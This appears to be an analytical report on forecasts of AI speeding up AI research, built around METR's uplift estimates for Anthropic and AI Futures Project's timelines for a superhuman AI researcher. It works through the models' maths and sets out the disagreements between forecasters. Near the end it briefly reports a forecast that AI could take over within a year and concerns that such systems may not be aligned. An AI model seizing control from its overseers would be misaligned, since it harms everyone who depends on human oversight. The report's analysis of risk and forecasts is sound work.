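| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Coding speed-up needed to get 8 times the code | Share of time spent coding | Labor uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
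| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift time to that work when AI speeds up coding. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which frees a lot of time. When code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough to produce that much code, so the two effects almost cancel.

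The weak point of this estimate is the 8-fold growth in code, because AI tends to write more lines than people do for the same function. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers added 1.2 to 2.6 times as much code when they could use AI. Dividing the 8 by 1.83, from the middle of that range, lowers the uplift to about 2.1. Researchers also ask AI for code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, much of which is barely useful. One of Kwa's colleagues at METR suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as necessary and that half of the rest might be worth very little. Real output would then have grown 2.7-fold, for an uplift of 1.6.

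Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5 from coding agents alone. Under Greenblatt's formula, that makes software progress about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. The estimate is at the low end of METR's range, but it is for the spring, before Anthropic had the models its staff were using in October, and it excludes any help with reading, planning or analysing results.

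### Why nobody has simply measured it

The obvious way to measure uplift is to compare people who are allowed to use AI with people who aren't. METR began a larger version of its 2025 trial in August of that year, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports that the results were unreliable. More and more programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who benefited most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured speed-up too low. It was also hard to record how long a task took when programmers ran several AI agents on different tasks at once.

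METR has since run a pilot comparing one AI with another. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

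Random assignment makes this better evidence than any poll, but the pilot tested only one task, chosen from the kind whose results are easy to measure by timing them. It can't show how far people would have got without AI. It does show that moving from one model to a later one can still nearly double the speed of some research work. OpenAI's survey implies a smaller speedup, a factor of 1.3, but it covers everything a researcher does.

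### Google DeepMind's two answers

If AI were already the main cause of progress, other leading companies should be accelerating too. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. Tadepalli finds that Google DeepMind's results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic.

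In November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported the remark in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. An interview is weaker evidence than a report with measurements, and a company launching products has reasons to sound impressive.

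But the two statements may be compatible. Because ideas get harder to find, even steady progress takes growing research effort, and AI could be supplying a good part of that effort. We can't infer from the lack of a speed-up what would have happened without AI.

Tadepalli had written off Google DeepMind, mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to have better internal models and would use them to stay ahead. But Google's latest public models have caught up, which Tadepalli argues is hard to explain if help from AI determines which company leads. Tadepalli concedes that Google's unreleased models may still be behind. Google also has a great deal of computing power, which may have compensated for weaker AI assistance.

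## What follows if the speed-up continues?

Five days after METR published its estimate for Anthropic, AI Futures Project used it in a forecast. Lifland and colleagues all think a superhuman AI researcher, which would make a company's human researchers unnecessary, will likely arrive in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, which would match top experts in virtually everything, arrives before 2028. Both predictions assume that nobody deliberately slows AI progress much.

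This was a large change from August, when Lifland and colleagues reported that their timelines had barely moved and even Kokotajlo gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

### What a pace of 1.7 means

Lifland and colleagues combine METR's doubled pace with its guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and infer that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their own model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, had given a less than 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by that much by November 2026.

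By their calculation, a pace of 1.7 is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. This is surprising because Lifland and Kokotajlo had put measurable progress at about 75% of the scenario's pace in July. At that rate, AI would have been almost five months behind the scenario by November, 19 months after its publication.

Both comparisons can be right, because the grades mostly cover what AI can do and how much it earns, while the newer figure covers how much it speeds up research. If both are right, AI is helping researchers more at a given level of ability than the scenario assumed. Davidson (2026) draws roughly this conclusion in *Updates from METR report*. Scores on the capabilities index rose by about two years' worth of progress over the period, which Davidson would not have expected to produce so much extra research labor.

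### Dates with and without further acceleration

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to get from the present pace to a date:

| Method | Does it assume further acceleration? | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Linear extrapolation of research taste | No | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of labor uplift | No | mid-2028 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's automation levels | No | late 2027 |
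| Extrapolation of uplift per index point | Yes, each point raises uplift by a larger factor | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Yes, it assumes a software intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| Full model, only runs with a pace of 1.7 | Yes, AI keeps speeding up research | February 2027 |

The first method extends the recent improvement in AI's research taste until it matches the best human researcher's. Lifland's inputs from December 2025 give a feel for the calculation. A top researcher then got 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as a median one, and each doubling of effective compute multiplied AI's taste by 2^0.248. An AI with the taste of a median researcher therefore needs

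log₂(3.7)/0.248 ≈ 7.6 doublings.

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimated, that takes 27 months. At twice the pace it takes 14. Here is the same calculation for other starting points:

| AI's taste at the start, compared with a median researcher | Wait at the old pace | Wait at twice the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Half as good | 42 months | 21 months |
| Equal | 27 months | 14 months |
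| 1.5 times as good | 19 months | 9 months |

Counting from September 2026, the middle row gives late 2028 at the old pace and November 2027 at the new one. This calculation assumes no acceleration after the start. The date depends heavily on how good AI's taste already is, which is hard to measure. Lifland and colleagues give two dates for this method, which differ only in whether they allow for uncertainty in the inputs.

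The second method extrapolates the labor uplift that Anthropic's staff report. Lifland and colleagues note that the self-reports may be too high, which would make the date too early, but also that assuming exponential growth may be too cautious. The third method suggests why growth could be faster. It uses an Anthropic graph showing the share of the company's research and development tasks that AI had automated to various degrees over time. If people concentrate on whatever AI can't yet do, as in Kwa's model, raising AI's share of the work from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% raises uplift from 2 to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10. Each step multiplies uplift by more than the one before, so linear growth in AI's share would make uplift grow faster than exponentially.

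The fourth method uses the percentage by which uplift rises with each point on the capabilities index. If a point adds 9%, uplift doubles every eight points, and if it adds 15%, uplift doubles every five. Lifland and colleagues conclude that this percentage must have been rising recently, and extend the rise in a straight line. They get December 2027 if the staff's self-reports are accurate, and July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier.

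Two of the three methods without further acceleration reach 2027, and the third misses it by about half a year. So a reader can reject superexponential growth and still get a date close to the forecasters'. These three methods don't use the shape of the time-horizon curve, which moved the date of the automated coder by five years in Kokotajlo's version of the December model. Naam's finding that horizons on real work are far shorter than benchmarks imply therefore doesn't directly refute them. They depend on the past year's rate lasting about one more year, and on Anthropic's data meaning what they seem to mean.

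That second condition makes the agreement between the methods less convincing. Most of the new evidence comes from one company over about a year, so an error in it would shift several of the dates together. If hiring or a one-time jump to larger models caused much more of the speed-up than METR believes, taste, uplift and automation would all seem further along than they are. Google DeepMind's report of no significant speed-up in October doesn't rule out the forecast, since one very fast company is enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher. But it leaves Anthropic as the only well-documented case of a speed-up.

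### Keeping only the runs that match

The February date comes from the full AI Futures Model. Lifland and colleagues kept the model and its input ranges unchanged, but used only the simulation runs in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. The new forecast is the median of those runs. Statisticians call this conditioning on the evidence, and it lets the model project what happens as AI takes over more of the research.

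The forecasters also tried requiring runs to match a second value, an AI-driven pace of 1.2 in May 2026. This made the predicted date later, even though it added evidence of an earlier speed-up. Runs that reach 1.7 in November typically grow so steeply that their pace was still below 1.2 in May, so the requirement removes the steepest ones.

A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that AI's own contribution (the pace minus 1) grows exponentially, and that we want to know when the pace reaches 5:

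| Pace in May 2026 | Pace in November 2026 | Doubling time of AI's contribution | Pace reaches 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 months | April 2027 |
| 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 months | July 2027 |
| 1.3 | 1.7 | 4.9 months | November 2027 |

A difference of 0.1 in the May figure moves the date by three or four months, but it is far too small to measure reliably.

The November figure is also rough. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace implies an AI-driven pace between 1.2 and 2.4. The February date is calculated as if 1.7 were correct. Since such a high figure was very unlikely under the model, a forecaster who trusted the model would normally suspect that the measurement was somewhat too high and settle on a lower figure.

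A more basic problem is that keeping only the runs that match the evidence can correct a model's inputs but not its structure. When fewer than one run in 25 matches, those runs may match for the wrong reasons. For example, if Anthropic gave its researchers far more experiment compute than the model projects, as Tadepalli suspects, the simulation could match the observed pace mainly by overestimating how good AI is at research. That error would then carry into every later month.

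A forecaster should also trust the whole model less after such a surprise. Someone who was 90% sure of the model, and thought the observation had a 30% chance under an unspecified alternative, should now be at most 55% sure of it.

In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026, which looks doubtful given other evidence. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that frontier agents had written. Neither test isolates taste, since writing a good paper takes other skills too, and Anthropic's unreleased models may be better than the ones tested. Still, February 2027 seems too early to take literally. The forecasters also use a simple extrapolation,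 which usually starts from a lower level of taste and gives a date five to seven months later.

Lifland and colleagues accept that their model was wrong and have looked for the reason in both its inputs and its structure. They call this analysis highly preliminary and came to no strong conclusions. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warn that the modelling may contain errors, but think it very unlikely that any would overturn the main result.

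### Does the speed-up compound?

Cotra argues that if researchers can now do in a month what used to take a year, they should soon have better AI, which will let them do the same work in even less time. Cotra calls this continued speed-up a reasonable default expectation, and says that extrapolating it naively implies superintelligence within a year.

Compounding of this kind leads to hyperbolic growth. Let p be the pace of progress and E the progress made so far, counted in years at the old pace. If each old-pace year of progress multiplies p by the same factor, then

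p = p₀·e^(cE) and dE/dt = p, which gives 1/p = 1/p₀ − c·t.

The reciprocal of the pace falls in a straight line, and the pace becomes infinite when the line reaches zero. Two measurements are enough to draw the line, so it is easy to see what different pairs would imply:

| AI-driven pace in May 2026 | In November 2026 | Old-pace years of progress in the next 12 months | Pace becomes infinite after |
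|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 36 months |
| 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 14 months |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | Unlimited | 6 months |

With the forecasters' two figures (the third row), AI would be progressing at ten times the old pace by November 2027. Superintelligence would arrive within the year if it would have taken less than about four years at the old pace. But the possible end dates range from six months to three years away for values consistent with METR's evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, makes the general point that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can change the dates dramatically, and that our observations of the past are noisy.

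The rule also assumes that the feedback stays as strong, even though ideas get harder to find and experiments need compute. Davidson breaks the feedback into three links and considers how METR's findings bear on each. The first link is that better AI adds research labor, and Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than before.

A shortage of compute would weaken the second link, from more labor to more research effort. Anthropic sped up even though its training compute did not grow faster, which counts against the most extreme view, that extra labor hardly helps at all. Davidson finds it more plausible that compute eventually caps progress at several times today's pace, which a doubling of the pace can't test. Some algorithms may also work only in very large models, so researchers can't find or use them until training runs grow. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks over the next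 12 months but was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

The third link runs from research effort to better AI. Progress seems to have become somewhat easier for reasons unrelated to AI's help, so Davidson rates this link a bit higher too. Something made Anthropic's progress faster, so anyone who doubts that AI did has to rate the link higher still, unless they think, as Tadepalli does, that hiring or experiment compute grew unusually fast.

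Davidson concludes that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than expected, and that an intelligence explosion afterwards has become more likely but could still go either way. If compute caps the pace in the third row of the table at 5 times the old pace, AI reaches the cap after nine or ten months. In the first 12 months it still makes as much progress as 3.2 years at the old pace, instead of 3.7. Such a cap would hardly delay a superhuman AI researcher expected in 2027, but it would prevent the runaway growth after that, when the forecast depends on AI extending its superhuman ability from research to everything else within months.

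### From AI research to everything else

The AI Futures Model treats TED-AI as another milestone in the same progression. It is usually expected soon after a superhuman AI researcher because, as Mowshowitz explains, a company can use such a researcher to build better AIs. Mowshowitz also quotes a remark that intelligence is partly the ability to fix one's own weaknesses. On this view, if an AI lacks some skill, finding out how to train that skill is itself an AI research problem.

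Tadepalli objects that METR's evidence does not bear on this step. METR studied how far AI has automated AI research at an AI company. People with long timelines usually expect the delay to come later, when AI has to learn fields where data are hard to collect and good work is hard to recognise. So METR's evidence shouldn't change the mind of someone who thought last year that progress would stall before AI mastered those fields. Tadepalli finds such a delay plausible but hasn't examined the question closely enough to argue for it.

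This seems right but incomplete. An AI researcher that improves a training method can often check the result within hours or days. It may take years to learn whether a legal strategy or a new drug works, and a more capable AI would need fewer such examples but would still need some. Faster research could reduce the amount of data required, but nobody has measured by how much. The forecasters' answer mostly restates the assumption that Tadepalli questions, because their model has general ability growing along with effective compute.

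Their estimates leave some room for a delay between a superhuman AI researcher and TED-AI. All of them think the superhuman researcher is more likely than not to arrive in 2027, but the lowest estimate for TED-AI before 2028 is 35%. Whoever gave that estimate must think there is at least a 15% chance that the superhuman researcher arrives in 2027 and TED-AI doesn't arrive by the end of that year.

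Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. They argue that most evaluations of AI's ability to improve itself use easily verified tasks. Choosing which research questions to pursue is open-ended, so if they are right, the gap could delay the superhuman AI researcher as well as the later step, TED-AI. Their first evidence is the rejected papers, and they plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models. If reviewers began to accept the newer models' papers while AI still did badly in other open-ended fields, their objection would be much weaker, but Tadepalli's would remain.

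### How others changed their forecasts

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming no slowdown. He agrees with the direction in which the forecasters moved but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Much of the shift also looks to him like a late reaction to what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting about themselves for months.

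According to Mowshowitz, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. These forecasts were largely responses to the same report, so they add little independent evidence about the date.

Lifland and colleagues want AI to advance more slowly than they forecast. They think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher with human intentions, and that China could probably steal the recipe for training one. They call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, or at least much slower development. If companies or governments agree, AI will arrive later than forecast, but the delay would not show that the forecasters were wrong about how fast it could have arrived.
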